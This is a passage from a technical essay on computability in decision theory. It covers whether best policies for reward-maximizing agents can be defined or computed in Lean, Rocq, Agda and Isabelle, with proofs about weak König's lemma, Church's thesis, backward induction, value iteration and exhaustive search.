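3. If $V$ attains this bound at some $\alpha$, every term of the sum is 0. Then all beginnings of $\alpha$ belong to $T$, and $\alpha$ is an infinite path.

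Anyone who can prove that maxima exist can therefore prove weak König's lemma.

The proof of the converse resembles the earlier proof that a halting oracle is enough to compute a best policy. The strings whose best continuations come close to the best attainable value form a tree, and its infinite paths are maximizers. Kawai keeps a string of length $n$ if a program establishes that its best continuation falls short of that value by less than $2^{-n}$, and drops it if the program establishes a shortfall of more than $2^{-(n+1)}$. The two ranges overlap, so the program always reaches an answer. For example, a string of length 3 with a shortfall of 0.1 can be either kept or dropped, because 0.1 is both below 1/8 and above 1/16.

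Diener's *Constructive Reverse Mathematics* (2018) lists more theorems equivalent to weak König's lemma, including Brouwer's fixed-point theorem for the square. The Lean proof that Nash equilibria exist relies on Brouwer's theorem, so it would raise the same problem in Agda. The equivalence still holds in classical logic if the base system has few means of defining functions. For example, *On two recent extensions of the Big Five of Reverse Mathematics* (2024) includes the maximum theorem on the interval from 0 to 1 in a list of classical equivalents.

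Weak König's lemma adds to LLPO the choice principle that a policy in the penalty game needs. For each program $e$, at least one of the two bits is safe, and a search would eventually expose an unsafe one. LLPO implies that a safe bit exists for each $e$, but combining these bits into one function takes choice. Forster (2020), in *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory*, proves that the lemma is equivalent to LLPO together with exactly this form of choice, for countably many two-way decisions whose wrong answers a search can expose.

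Lean's `agent` is stronger than the lemma because it is a single function that picks a policy for every continuous utility function. For each real number $x$, let $v_x$ give a policy the value $x$ if it opens with A and 0 if it opens with B. The first pull of `agent` is then A for $x > 0$ and B for $x < 0$, so it jumps at 0. *Sometimes tame, sometimes wild* (2024) calls a function that picks a maximum point for every continuous function the "uniform" version of the maximum theorem, and lists it next to the existence of a discontinuous function on the real numbers. Suppose the pull at $x = 0$ is A. Given any infinite sequence of bits, let $x$ be $-2^{-n}$ if the first 1 is at position $n$, and 0 if there is no 1. The pull is A exactly when the sequence contains no 1, so `agent` can be used to decide the halting problem. Weak König's lemma is too weak for this, since by the low basis theorem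 its paths need not decide halting.

### Rocq: an existence proof that yields no data

Rocq has a universe `Prop` for statements, as Lean does, and its usual `exists` produces a statement in `Prop`. Taking the policy out of such a proof fails:

```coq
Inductive machine := A | B.
Inductive light := green | red.
Definition history := list (machine * light).
Definition policy := history -> machine.
```

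Definition is_best (v : policy -> R) (p : policy) : Prop :=
  forall q, v q <= v p.

Definition agent (v : policy -> R) (h : exists p, is_best v p) : policy :=
  match h with ex_intro _ p _ => p end.
```

Rocq reports an "incorrect elimination" of `h` and explains that "proofs can be eliminated only to build proofs", whereas this `match` would produce data. *Proof Assistants*, lecture notes from the MPRI master's programme in Paris, has a smaller example with a copy of the two truth values in `Prop`. A function can convert ordinary truth values to the copies, but Rocq rejects every attempt to convert the copies back.

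Lean rejects the same `match`, and the only difference here is that Lean's users can use `Classical.choice` instead. Rocq has different reasons for the ban. It doesn't treat all proofs of a statement as equal by default, so a function could in principle return 3 for one proof and 7 for another. But a statement in Rocq's `Prop` may quantify over all statements, including itself, and Forster notes that Rocq would be inconsistent without some restriction on extracting data from proofs. The restriction also lets users assume classical logic for statements and still run their programs.

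One exception allows searches like the one Miller wrote in Lean. If `f` is a function from natural numbers to truth values, a proof that `f n` is true for some `n` yields such an `n`, and Forster proves a version that returns the least one. This method can't define the agent, because no yes-or-no test recognises best policies and no list contains all the policies to test.

Rocq also has a type of pairs like Agda's, `{p : policy | is_best v p}`, from which a user can extract the policy. An author can therefore decide for each theorem whether others may use its witness as data. The choice makes little difference for a best policy, because neither form of the theorem can be proved without axioms for all uniformly continuous utility functions.

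Even excluded middle may not be enough. The compactness proof builds a policy whose choice at each history depends on whether infinitely many of the remaining policies pull A there. Excluded middle proves that either infinitely many do or they don't, but this proof is in `Prop`, and a policy must return a machine, which is data. Turning these proofs into a function in Rocq requires an axiom of *unique choice*, which provides a function whenever each input has exactly one correct output. Forster conjectures that excluded middle is consistent in Rocq with the assumption that every function on the natural numbers is computable. If so, excluded middle alone can't prove that the penalty game has a best policy, even as a statement in `Prop`.

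### Axioms restore the definition

It is a common claim that every definition in Agda or Rocq is an algorithm. That is true of closed terms without axioms, meaning definitions that depend on no assumptions and no unspecified inputs. Pédrot (2024), in *Upon This Quote I Will Build My Church Thesis*, points out that for every closed function from natural numbers to natural numbers in Martin-Löf type theory, one can systematically write down a program and a proof, inside the theory, that the program computes the function. The guarantee ends as soon as the user adds an axiom such as excluded middle:

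```agda
postulate
  lem : (X : Set) → X ⊎ ¬ X

halts : Program → Bool
halts c with lem (HaltsOn c 0)
... | inj₁ _ = true
... | inj₂ _ = false
```

`HaltsOn c 0` is the type of proofs that program `c` halts on input 0. Agda accepts `halts` without a mark like Lean's `noncomputable`, although no program computes the halting function. When Agda compiles the definition to Haskell, it replaces `lem` with an error that stops the program when execution reaches it.

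The same postulate, `lem`, fills the hole in `exists-best`. Agda's "or" is data, so a policy can use the result of `lem` to choose which machine to pull at each history, and the user needs no separate choice axiom. In Rocq, excluded middle is in `Prop`, so a policy can't use it to make that choice.

Agda's `--safe` flag rejects any file that contains a postulate. It also forbids the instructions that turn off the termination check, which rules out a copy of Carneiro's unmarked halting function. A user can still assume `lem` as an explicit hypothesis under `--safe`. Every result then has the form "given excluded middle, ...", and `halts` becomes a legitimate program that takes `lem` as an input, though nobody can supply that input.

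This postulate leads to a contradiction in some modes of Agda. *Internalizing Extensions* (2025) explains that each extension or axiom a user enables creates a different theory, and that some can't be combined. Agda's cubical mode includes *univalence*, which makes types equal if their elements can be matched up one to one. Swapping `true` and `false` matches `Bool` with itself, so the swap would have to leave `lem`'s result for `Bool` unchanged. But that result would have to be either `true` or `false`, and the swap changes both. People who work with univalence therefore assume excluded middle only for types with at most one element.

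Rocq's standard library contains an axiom of *indefinite description*, which does what `Classical.choose` does in Lean:

```coq
From Stdlib Require Import IndefiniteDescription.

Definition agent (v : policy -> R) (h : exists p, is_best v p) : policy :=
  proj1_sig (constructive_indefinite_description _ h).
```

Rocq accepts this definition, again without a mark. The command `Print Assumptions agent` lists the axiom, as `#print axioms` would in Lean. When extracting an OCaml program, Rocq drops the proofs, prints a warning, and inserts an exception labelled "AXIOM TO BE REALIZED" where the axiom's code should be. A programmer can replace the exception with code, but no program could satisfy the axiom for every property.

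MathComp-Analysis, a large Rocq library for topology and real analysis, assumes indefinite description, functional extensionality and propositional extensionality as axioms. These imply excluded middle by Diaconescu's argument, so the library's users can reason classically, much as Lean users do.

Isabelle/HOL, in which Parsert and Kaliszyk formalized the utility theorem, has had choice in its logic from the start. The expression `SOME x. P x` works like Lean's `Classical.epsilon`. The library's `arg_max` is defined with `SOME`, and a direct definition of the agent takes one line:

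```isabelle
definition agent :: "(policy ⇒ real) ⇒ policy" where
  "agent v = (SOME p. ∀q. v q ≤ v p)"
```

In Isabelle, the definition needs neither a `noncomputable` marker nor a proof that a best policy exists. The user needs that proof only to show that `agent v` is optimal. The user cannot export the definition directly as a program, because the code generator has no rule for computing `SOME`. If the specification singles out one policy, as that of `strictAgent` does, the user can prove the definition equal to `rule` and generate code from that equation, as with `csimp` in Lean.

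Avoiding choice in Lean doesn't give the guarantee that axiom-free Agda gives. In the forum discussion that Xu (2025) opened, *Theorem for "finite choice"?*, Terence Tao proved without the axiom of choice that every function onto a finite set has a right inverse. Lean kept reporting `Classical.choice` until he replaced an automated proof step and a general lemma about ordered number systems with facts about natural numbers. Miller then questioned what such an effort achieves, giving a proof of "True and True" that uses propositional extensionality but not choice. When Lean tries to compute a number by taking this proof apart, the evaluation goes into an infinite loop. A choice-free existence proof in Lean may therefore fail to yield a witness when evaluated.

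### Assuming that every function is computable

Some constructive mathematicians, notably the Russian school around Andrei Markov, instead assume that every function from natural numbers to natural numbers can be computed by a program, an axiom they call *Church's thesis*. Yamada (2020), in *Game semantics of Martin-Löf type theory, part III*, distinguishes it from the Church–Turing thesis, the informal claim that the recursive functions are exactly the ones people can compute. Church's thesis is a formula that a type theory may prove, refute or leave undecided.

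In Lean it is false, because `agent` is a counterexample for the penalty game:

```lean
example (hc : Continuous (envValue penaltyEnv)) :
    ¬ ∀ p : Policy, Computable p :=
  fun h => agent_not_computable hc (h _)
```

This refutes the axiom for policies, and numbering the histories and machines carries the result over to functions on the natural numbers.

Forster examined which assumptions refute Church's thesis in Rocq, and checked all the results with it. Weak König's lemma refutes the thesis, because Kleene's tree has no computable path. So does unique choice combined with a weak form of excluded middle, by which every search either fails or doesn't fail. Each program then either runs forever or doesn't, and unique choice gives a function that decides the halting problem. All these refutations combine some classical logic with some choice, and Forster suspects that neither alone can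 refute the thesis.

Whether all total functions can have programs also depends on what "has a program" means. If it means only that a program exists, as with `exists` in Rocq, Andrew Swan and Taichi Uemura showed that Church's thesis, which says that all total functions are computable, is consistent even with univalence. If it means a pair, as with `Σ` in Agda, the thesis requires a function that takes any `f` and returns a program for it. Knapp (2020), in *Partial Functions and Recursion in Univalent Type Theory*, describes this as the difference between computability as a property and computability as structure. The thesis is false for structure in Knapp's setting, by an argument due to Anne Troelstra.

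The argument needs *function extensionality*, the principle that functions that agree on every input are equal. Suppose a function `code` returns, for each function `f`, a program that computes it. Then comparing `code f` with the code of the constant function 0 decides whether `f` is 0 everywhere. If the codes are the same, both functions have the same program, so `f` is 0 everywhere. If `f` is 0 everywhere, it equals the constant function by extensionality, so the codes are the same. Now let `f n` be 1 if a given program has halted within `n` steps, and 0 otherwise. Comparing codes then decides whether that program ever halts. By Church's thesis, this decision procedure has a program, which contradicts the undecidability of the halting problem. Lean derives function extensionality from quotient soundness, so it refutes the `Σ` version even without choice.

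Martin-Löf type theory doesn't include function extensionality, and experts had long regarded the consistency of the `Σ` version with this theory as a difficult open problem. An earlier model had established it only for a reduced theory that lacks the rule for simplifying the body of a function. Pédrot solved the problem by adding three operations to the full theory. One returns the code of a function, another counts the steps the code takes on a given input, and the third proves that the result is correct. All three compute only when their arguments contain no free variables.

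Functions that the theory's own simplification rules identify must get the same code, which is difficult to ensure. Pédrot therefore simplifies a function as far as possible before encoding it, and removes the details in which equal functions can still differ. Functions that agree on all inputs but don't simplify to the same expression may get different codes. In Agda, for example, `0 + n` simplifies to `n`, but `n + 0` doesn't, so adding 0 on the left and adding 0 on the right would have different codes. The extended theory is consistent, every computation in it ends, and every closed term for a natural number simplifies to a numeral. Pédrot checked the proof in Rocq, assuming that a suitable internal evaluator for programs exists.

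In a theory with Church's thesis, the penalty game has no best policy, so the theorem `exists_best` is false for it. Every policy in such a theory has a program, so every policy receives a penalty at some step, and a policy such as `nearBest`, with enough accuracy, does better. But the game does have a best policy in ordinary set theory, which is a model of Martin-Löf type theory. The type theory at the core of Agda can therefore neither prove nor refute that a best policy exists.

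In classical mathematics, a search finds the best policy of a computable problem whenever there is only one. Uniqueness helps less here. Kawai shows that the maximum theorem for functions with at most one maximum point is equivalent to Brouwer's *fan theorem*, by which a tree of bit strings with no infinite path has a greatest length. Constructively, "at most one" means that of any two different policies, at least one falls short of the best attainable value. Under Church's thesis, the penalty game meets this condition because every policy falls short, but no policy is best. The search for a unique best policy waits until every alternative has been ruled out. The fan theorem guarantees in general that this wait ends, but Martin-Löf type theory doesn't prove the fan theorem.

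## Which maximizers can be written as programs?

A program can return a best option if there are finitely many options and it can compare their utilities exactly. Otherwise, it can often return an option whose utility is within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best.

### Finitely many options with rational utilities

The simplest maximizer goes through a list and remembers the best option so far:

```lean
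def pick {α : Type} (u : α → ℚ) : α → List α → α
  | best, []      => best
  | best, x :: xs => if u best < u x then pick u x xs else pick u best xs

theorem pick_spec {α : Type} (u : α → ℚ) (a : α) (l : List α) :
    pick u a l ∈ a :: l ∧ ∀ x ∈ a :: l, u x ≤ u (pick u a l)
```

`ℚ` is the type of fractions, which Lean stores as pairs of whole numbers and compares exactly. The function takes its first option separately from the list, so it always has an option to return. The theorem states that the result is one of the options and that no option has a higher utility. The proof uses induction on the list to show that, after each step, `best` has at least as high a utility as every option checked so far. For $m$ options, the program makes $m - 1$ comparisons.

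`pick` compares options with a strict `<`, so a later option replaces the current one only if it is better, and `pick` returns the first of several best options. In the two-pull slot-machine problem, four of the 32 tables tie for best at 23/5, and `pick` returns whichever comes first in the list. It still returns that table if other tables are deleted from the list, which `Classical.choose` doesn't guarantee.

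Mathlib's version is `List.argmax`, which has the same tie rule and returns `none` for an empty list. In Rocq's MathComp library, `[arg max_(i > i0) F i]` denotes an element of a finite type at which `F` is largest, where `i0` is a default element. The lemma `arg_maxP` proves that this element meets its specification. The definition takes the first element at which `F` is at least as large as at every other element. This is convenient in proofs but can take about $m^2$ comparisons.

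### Real utilities

`List.argmax` also accepts utilities in `ℝ`, but a definition that uses it this way must be marked `noncomputable`, because it compares real numbers by classical choice, as `euFiltered` does. No program could replace that comparison, because Mathlib represents a real number by sequences of fractions that may converge arbitrarily slowly, and sequences with the same limit represent the same number, even if their first million terms differ.

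Suppose a program takes such a sequence, always returns `true` or `false`, and gives the same answer for all sequences that represent the same number. Given a sequence for $x$, it answers after reading finitely many terms. A sequence that starts with those terms and continues with the terms of a sequence for $y$ represents $y$, but the program reads the same terms and gives the same answer. It therefore gives the same answer for every real number, so it can't even test whether a number is negative.

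An approximate maximizer can be written as a program if each utility comes with a program that returns a fraction within any requested distance of it. The maximizer computes every utility to within $\varepsilon/2$ and applies `pick` to the fractions. The option it returns is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, since each of the two fractions in a comparison is off by at most $\varepsilon/2$. However, its choice depends on the fractions as well as on the real numbers they approximate. If two options are both worth 1/3, the fractions might be 0.333 and 0.334 on one run and 0.334 and 0.333 on another, and the maximizer would choose differently.

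### Planning a fixed number of steps ahead

An agent that acts forever has uncountably many policies, but discounting lets it ignore the distant future. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that is best for the first $n$ rewards can be beaten by at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, because another policy can gain on it only after those rewards. The same bound was used to show that the value is continuous. For $\gamma = 0.9$, planning $n = 66$ steps ahead is enough to come within $\varepsilon = 0.01$ of the optimum, since $0.9^{66}/0.1 \approx 0.0096$. With $n = 65$ the bound is about 0.0106, which is too large.

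*Backward induction* finds a best plan for $n$ steps by working out the last decision first, as in the two-pull problem. With rational inputs it is an ordinary Lean program:

```lean
def plan (prob : History → Machine → Light → ℚ)
    (pay : Machine → Light → ℚ) (γ : ℚ) : ℕ → History → ℚ × Machine
  | 0,     _ => (0, .B)
  | n + 1, h =>
    let q := fun m =>
      prob h m .green *
        (pay m .green + γ * (plan prob pay γ n (h ++ [(m, .green)])).1) +
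      prob h m .red *
        (pay m .red + γ * (plan prob pay γ n (h ++ [(m, .red)])).1)
    let a := q .A
    let b := q .B
    if a < b then (b, .B) else (a, .A)
```

For `n` remaining pulls after history `h`, `plan` returns the best attainable expected payoff and a machine that achieves it, choosing A in a tie. The function `q` gives the value of pulling a machine now and playing optimally afterwards. The agent's policy is `fun h => (plan prob pay (9/10) (66 - h.length) h).2`. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so after 66 or more pulls `n` is 0 and the policy pulls B.

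In the slot-machine problem, the agent therefore abandons machine A after 66 pulls, even if A has turned out to be good. Dividing the payoffs by 4 puts them between 0 and 1, and a good A then pays 0.375 more per pull than B. The expected loss is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.9^{66} \cdot 0.375/0.1 \approx 0.0018$, well below the permitted 0.01.

The calculation also works with approximate probabilities and payoffs. If the program knows the value of each pull to within 0.00002, each choice is at most 0.00004 worse than the best one. Discounted over all the steps, these losses add up to at most 0.0004, and the total loss is still below 0.01.

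The policy is computable, but computing it is far from feasible. `plan` calls itself four times for each pull, so choosing the first machine takes more than $4^{66} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{39}$ calls. A table of the whole policy would need one row for each history of length less than 66, or $(4^{66}-1)/3 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{39}$ rows. Filling it in at a billion rows per second would take about $6 \times 10^{22}$ years.

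A program can avoid this if a short summary of the history contains everything that matters for the future. The slot-machine problem has only three situations: A is untested, good or faulty. Backward induction over situations instead of histories has to evaluate two machines in three situations at each of 66 steps, or 396 cases.

### Planning with a supplied argmax

Botta, Jansson and colleagues (2016), in *Sequential decision problems, dependent types and generic solutions*, wrote a general version of backward induction in Idris, a programming language in which, as in Lean, programmers can also state and prove theorems. The user describes the states, the actions available in each state, the transitions and the rewards. The user also supplies two functions, `max` and `argmax`, with proofs that for every state $x$, every function $f$ on the actions available there and every such action $y$,

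$$f(y) \le \mathtt{max}(x, f) \quad\text{and}\quad f(\mathtt{argmax}(x, f)) = \mathtt{max}(x, f).$$

The framework then returns a list of decision rules, one per step, and a proof that the list is optimal. The proof uses Bellman's principle of optimality. Suppose a list $ps$ of rules is optimal from the second step onwards, and $p$ is a best first rule to combine with it. Take any rival, with first rule $p'$ and remaining rules $ps'$. Replacing $ps'$ with $ps$ can't lower the rival's value, because $ps$ is optimal from every state. Replacing $p'$ with $p$ then can't lower it either, because $p$ is a best first rule to combine with $ps$. So $p$ followed by $ps$ is at least as good as the rival.

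The supplied `argmax` is needed only to find $p$. If each state has finitely many actions, a search like `pick` is enough. Without that assumption, the framework gives an algorithm only relative to a method that the user must find. In Lean the same assumption looks like this:

```lean
structure Maximizer (C : Type) where
  argmax : (C → ℚ) → C
  spec : ∀ f c, f c ≤ f (argmax f)
```

A planner that takes a `Maximizer C` as an input compiles without the `noncomputable` mark, whatever `C` is. For the two machines, one can build a `Maximizer` from `pick`, and the planner runs. If one builds it from `Classical.choose` instead, the combined definition needs the mark. For the natural numbers no `Maximizer` exists, because the function $f(n) = n$ has no largest value. The planner still compiles and its correctness theorem is still true, but nobody can use the planner because there is no `Maximizer`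 to give it.

Brede and Botta (2020) use a weaker requirement in *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction*. Their `cvalargmax` has to maximize only the functions that arise in the decision problem, which give the value of an action followed by a particular list of rules. This can make it possible to write the maximizer as a program even when the set of actions is infinite. For example, if an action is any fraction $a$, the state is a fraction $x$ and the only reward is $-(a-x)^2$, then the best action is $a = x$, and the program can return $x$ without searching.

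CSLib, the Lean library for computer science, also tends to use functions rather than bare existence statements. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (Henson and Montesi, 2026) gives the example of infinite types. Mathlib's `Infinite α` only states that a type is infinite, whereas CSLib's `HasFresh α` contains a function that takes any finite set of elements and returns one outside it. A program can call this function when it needs a new variable name.

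An executable planner also needs a suitable type of numbers. Botta and colleagues write $\mathbb{R}$ for the type of rewards, but their proof uses lemmas about `Double`, Idris's floating-point numbers. One of these lemmas, $x \le x$, is false for the value "not a number", which results from dividing 0 by 0, so the guarantee covers only calculations that avoid that value. Brede and Botta leave the type of values to the user, who must supply an ordering in which any two values are comparable. Exact real numbers don't meet this requirement in Idris without an axiom, since comparing them is the problem that led to LLPO in Agda.

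### When the planner maximizes the wrong quantity

A correct `argmax` may not maximize the agent's objective if it is applied to a different function. The framework lets the user choose a *measure*, which combines uncertain outcomes into one number, such as their average or the worst case. It applies the measure after every step, whereas an agent's objective is usually the measure of the total rewards over whole sequences of steps. Brede and Botta show that the stepwise value can differ from this objective.

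Their example is a toy climate problem in which the world is in a good or a bad state and the agent chooses high or low emissions. If the world starts in the good state and the agent chooses high, low and then high emissions, five courses of events are possible, with total rewards 7, 5, 5, 3 and 1. If the measure is the sum, the objective is 21, but the step-by-step calculation gives 13 because it counts an early reward only once, even when several courses of events share it.

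This difference can lead backward induction to choose the wrong action. Suppose there are two steps, and only the first earns a reward. Action A earns 3 and leads to a state with two possible outcomes at the second step. Action B earns 4 and leads to a state with only one. Backward induction values A at 3 and B at 4, so the planner takes B. But a sum over complete courses of events counts A's reward once for each of its two outcomes, which makes A worth 6 and leaves B at 4.

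Brede and Botta prove that backward induction is correct under three conditions:

- The measure of a single certain outcome is that outcome.
- Combining outcomes in stages gives the same result as combining them all at once.
- Adding a fixed reward to every outcome raises the measure by the same amount.

The sum violates the third condition, because adding 1 to each of two outcomes raises their sum by 2. Expected value and worst case satisfy all three.

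### Value iteration and policy iteration

Brede and Botta's planner needs the number of steps in advance. For a discounted Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, a planner can instead look for a *stationary* policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state and can be followed indefinitely.

*Value iteration* starts with an estimate of each state's value and repeatedly applies the Bellman operator to it. *Policy iteration* starts with a policy, calculates its value in every state, switches to whichever action looks best given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. In the slot-machine problem with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose policy iteration starts with the policy of always pulling B, which is worth 25 in every state.

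1. In the good situation, A is worth $4 + 0.9 \times 25 = 26.5$, so the policy switches to A there. In the untested situation, A is worth only $2 + 0.9 \times 25 = 24.5$, so the policy stays with B.
2. The good situation is now worth 40. Testing A is therefore worth $2 + 0.9 \times (\tfrac12 \cdot 40 + \tfrac12 \cdot 25) = 31.25$, more than 25, and the policy switches to A in the untested situation as well.
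3. No further switch helps, so the policy is optimal.

*CertRL* (2020) describes a Rocq library proving that both methods converge in the limit to an optimum among stationary policies. The library also proves that applying the Bellman operator $n$ times gives the optimal value for $n$ steps, which is the mathematics behind backward induction.

A later account of the library, *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022), highlights a proof rule called *contraction coinduction*. A contraction brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, so repeating it from any starting point leads to the same fixed point. If a contraction maps a nonempty closed set into itself, the set contains the fixed point, because an iteration that starts in the set never leaves it.

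The rule gives a short proof that a round of policy iteration never lowers the value of any state. Let $V$ be the value of the old policy, and let $S$ be the one-step lookahead operator for the new policy. The new policy picks the actions that look best under $V$, so $S(V) \ge V$ in every state. Applying $S$ to any estimate that is at least $V$ gives at least $S(V)$, which is at least $V$. By the rule, the fixed point of $S$, which is the new policy's value, is also at least $V$.

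A program needs a stopping rule, which convergence in the limit doesn't provide. A standard test is to measure how much one application of the Bellman operator changes the estimate. If the change is at most $d$ in every state, then the policy that picks the actions that look best under that estimate loses at most $2d/(1-\gamma)$. This is because repeated applications change the estimate by at most $d, \gamma d, \gamma^2 d, \ldots$, so the estimate is within $d/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal value. By the same argument, it is within $d/(1-\gamma)$ of the value of the chosen policy.

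For $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permitted loss of 0.01, the test requires $d \le 0.0005$. In the slot-machine problem with its original payoffs, value iteration from 0 meets this on its 87th round, after evaluating $87 \times 6 = 522$ cases. The best-looking actions are already correct after the first round, but the test can't confirm this that early.

*Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2022) verifies methods for the same class of problems in Isabelle/HOL. In its standard setup, Isabelle's code generator represents real numbers as fractions, which a program can compare, so a user can prove a theorem about real utilities and run the resulting program on rational ones.

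The stopping test also lets a verified program check an estimate proposed by a fast, unverified one. The verified program needs to apply the Bellman operator only once to find out how good the resulting policy is. Even one application is too slow if there are too many states, and 30 yes-or-no features are enough to distinguish more than a billion states. Computing exact values for every state is then infeasible, so *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) uses policy iteration with approximate values.

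### Searching infinitely many policies

Backward induction relies on the utility being a sum of rewards. For other utility functions, a program may have to search the space of policies directly. *Exhaustible sets in higher-type computation* (Escardó, 2008) studies infinite sets that a program can search completely in finite time. The program, called a *selection function*, takes a yes-or-no test on the set and returns an element that passes the test if any element does. Running the test on that element then shows whether any element passes.

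For a set of two elements, the program tries the first and returns the second if the first fails. For infinite sequences of bits, a few lines in the programming language Haskell are enough:

```haskell
search :: ([Bool] -> Bool) -> [Bool]
search p = if p (True : a) then True : a else False : b
  where a = search (\s -> p (True : s))
        b = search (\s -> p (False : s))
```

The program fixes the first bit as `True`, looks for the best continuation `a`, and tests the result. If the test fails, no sequence that starts with `True` passes, so the program fixes the first bit as `False` instead. The recursion has no base case, but Haskell calculates only the bits that the test reads. If the test is "the second bit is `False`", the program fixes the first bit as `True`, finds that `True` fails as the second bit, and uses `False` there instead, without calculating the third bit.

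The search always ends if the test halts on every sequence. Each run of the test reads finitely many bits, and some fixed number of bits is enough for all sequences. Otherwise, the finite strings on which the test hasn't finished would form an infinite tree. By weak König's lemma, that tree would have an infinite path, and the test would never halt on it.

Cantor space is therefore searchable although it is uncountable. The natural numbers are not searchable, because a program that searched them could test "this program halts within $n$ steps" for all $n$ at once and so decide the halting problem. Escardó shows that a countable product of searchable sets is searchable, so the set of policies of an agent with three or more actions is also searchable if the number of actions is finite.

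A selection function can search for a policy whose approximate value reaches a given threshold. It can't search directly for a best policy, because no program can test in general whether a policy is best. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and a program returns a fraction in that range within $\varepsilon/4$ of any policy's value. The maximizer finds the highest of the thresholds $0, \varepsilon/2, \varepsilon, \ldots$ that some policy's fraction reaches, and returns that policy. No other policy's fraction is higher by $\varepsilon/2$ or more, and the two approximation errors add at most $\varepsilon/2$, so the policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ there are 201 thresholds, and binary search finds the right one in at most eight searches.

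*Exact Real Search* (Ambridge, 2024) develops search and optimization of this kind in Agda. Agda rejects the Haskell program because it can't verify that the recursion terminates, and it doesn't assume that every test reads a bounded number of bits. Ambridge therefore requires each test to come with such a bound. Fixing one bit lowers the bound by one, so Agda can verify that the search terminates.

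For optimization, Ambridge proves that a function $f$ from a space $X$ to a space $Y$ has an approximate minimum to any requested precision, and the proof yields a program that finds it. In both spaces, a natural number measures how close two points are. For sequences of bits, it is the number of initial bits on which they agree. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- $X$ has at least one point, and for each precision there is a finite list of points such that every point of $X$ is that close to one on the list.
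- $f$ is *uniformly continuous*, with the details as data: for each output precision, the user supplies an input precision that guarantees it.
- $Y$ has an approximate ordering for each precision. A program can decide this ordering, any two points are comparable in it, and points that agree to that precision count as equal.

The proof takes the finite list for the required input precision and finds the point on it where $f$ is smallest, using a search like `pick`. Any other point of $X$ is close to one on the list, so its value can't be lower by more than the precision allows. Replacing $f$ with its negative turns a minimizer into a maximizer.

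The approximate ordering is needed because Agda can't compare infinite sequences exactly. Ambridge shows that an exact comparison in dictionary order would decide whether an arbitrary infinite sequence of bits is all 1s.

A complete search also avoids a common failure of faster methods. One of Ambridge's examples is minimizing $f(x) = x^6 - x^4 + x^3 + x^2$ between $-1.1$ and $1$. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill, ends up near $x = 0$ if it starts at $x = 0.5$, because $f$ is lower at 0 than at the points around it. The lowest point is near $x = -0.900$, where $f$ is about $-0.044$.

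The general method can need a very long list. For policies, input precision means the number of histories on which two policies agree. Covering all histories shorter than 66 in the slot-machine problem would take a list of $2^{1.8 \times 10^{39}}$ policies, whereas backward induction needs about $10^{40}$ steps because it chooses an action for each history separately. Ambridge notes that the program has to write out the whole list before it can start searching, and that tests on sequences run somewhat faster with the bit-by-bit method. The thesis also includes Java programs that use *branch and bound*, which discards a whole region when a bound on its values shows that it can't contain the minimum.

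## When does it matter that the agent is not a program?

A theorem about `agent` may describe a policy that nobody can run. To apply the theorem to a program, one has to check that the theorem's conclusion still holds when the program replaces the policy. A different problem arises when the agent is part of its environment, because an environment that simulates the agent needs a program that it can run.

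### Which theorems carry over to programs

A theorem about all policies also applies to programs. In the slot-machine problem with endless pulls and $\gamma = 0.8$, no policy has a value above 15, so no program does either, even if the proof of that bound uses `agent`.

A theorem about every best policy covers a program only if the program is itself a best policy. In the slot-machine problem, every best policy switches to B if the first pull of A shows red. The policy `rule` is best, so the theorem applies to it. In the penalty game, every best policy avoids all penalties, but no program is a best policy, so that theorem doesn't apply to any program.

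A theorem about every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is more useful than one about the exact maximizer alone, because programs often come that close. In the slot-machine problem, policies that start with B have value at most 14.5, so any program within 0.4 of the best value starts with A. In the penalty game, a penalty at step $t$ lowers the value by $0.8^t$. Since $0.8^{30} \approx 0.0012$, a program within 0.001 of the best value gets no penalty at steps 0 to 30.

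Near-optimal policies can lack a property that every optimal policy has. Suppose only two policies are available. Policy $p$ is worth 1 and leaves the machines intact, while policy $q$ is worth 0.999 and breaks one. Every optimal policy leaves the machines intact, but a program that follows $q$ is $\varepsilon$-optimal for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Choosing $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ rules out $q$ in this problem, but not in a similar problem where $q$ is worth 0.9999.

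If a property depends on only finitely many histories and every best policy has it, then in any one problem with a continuous value there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value also has it. The policies without the property form a closed, and therefore compact, set. If this set is not empty, the value reaches a maximum on it, which is below the overall best value because the set contains no best policy. Any positive $\varepsilon$ smaller than the gap works. A program that can calculate the values of policies to any accuracy can find such an $\varepsilon$ by calculating both maxima more and more accurately until their error bounds no longer overlap.

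"Opens with A" is a property of this kind, but "never gets a penalty" depends on infinitely many histories. No program in the penalty game has that second property, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

Theorems about how `Classical.choose` picks a policy don't carry over to $\varepsilon$-optimal programs. Lean can prove that `agent` is the same policy for the utility functions $V$ and $2V + 3$, but $\varepsilon$-optimal programs for these two functions may break ties differently.

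### When the environment contains the agent

The environments so far react to the agent's actions. An environment could also contain a predictor that runs the agent's program in advance. In Lean, such an environment takes a program as an input:

```lean
def simEnv (k : ℕ) (c : Prog) (h : History) (a : Machine) : Light :=
  if evaln k c (Encodable.encode h) = some (bit a) then .red else .green
```

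The light turns red if the program `c`, run on the current history with the bound `k`, returns the machine that the agent pulls. If the computation exceeds the bound, there is no prediction and the light is green.

Lean rejects an attempt to put the argmax agent into this environment:

```lean
example (v : Policy → ℝ) (hv : Continuous v) :=
  simEnv 1000 (agent v hv)
-- type mismatch: `agent v hv` is a `Policy`, not a `Prog`
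```

A user who can prove `Computable (agent v hv)` can obtain a program from that proof with `Classical.choose`. No such proof exists for the penalty game, because the statement is false. Even when the agent is computable, many programs compute the same policy, and `simEnv` gives red lights to a fast one but not to a slow one that exceeds the bound. The reward therefore depends on the program, so a utility function of type `Policy → ℝ`, which depends only on the policy, can't represent it.

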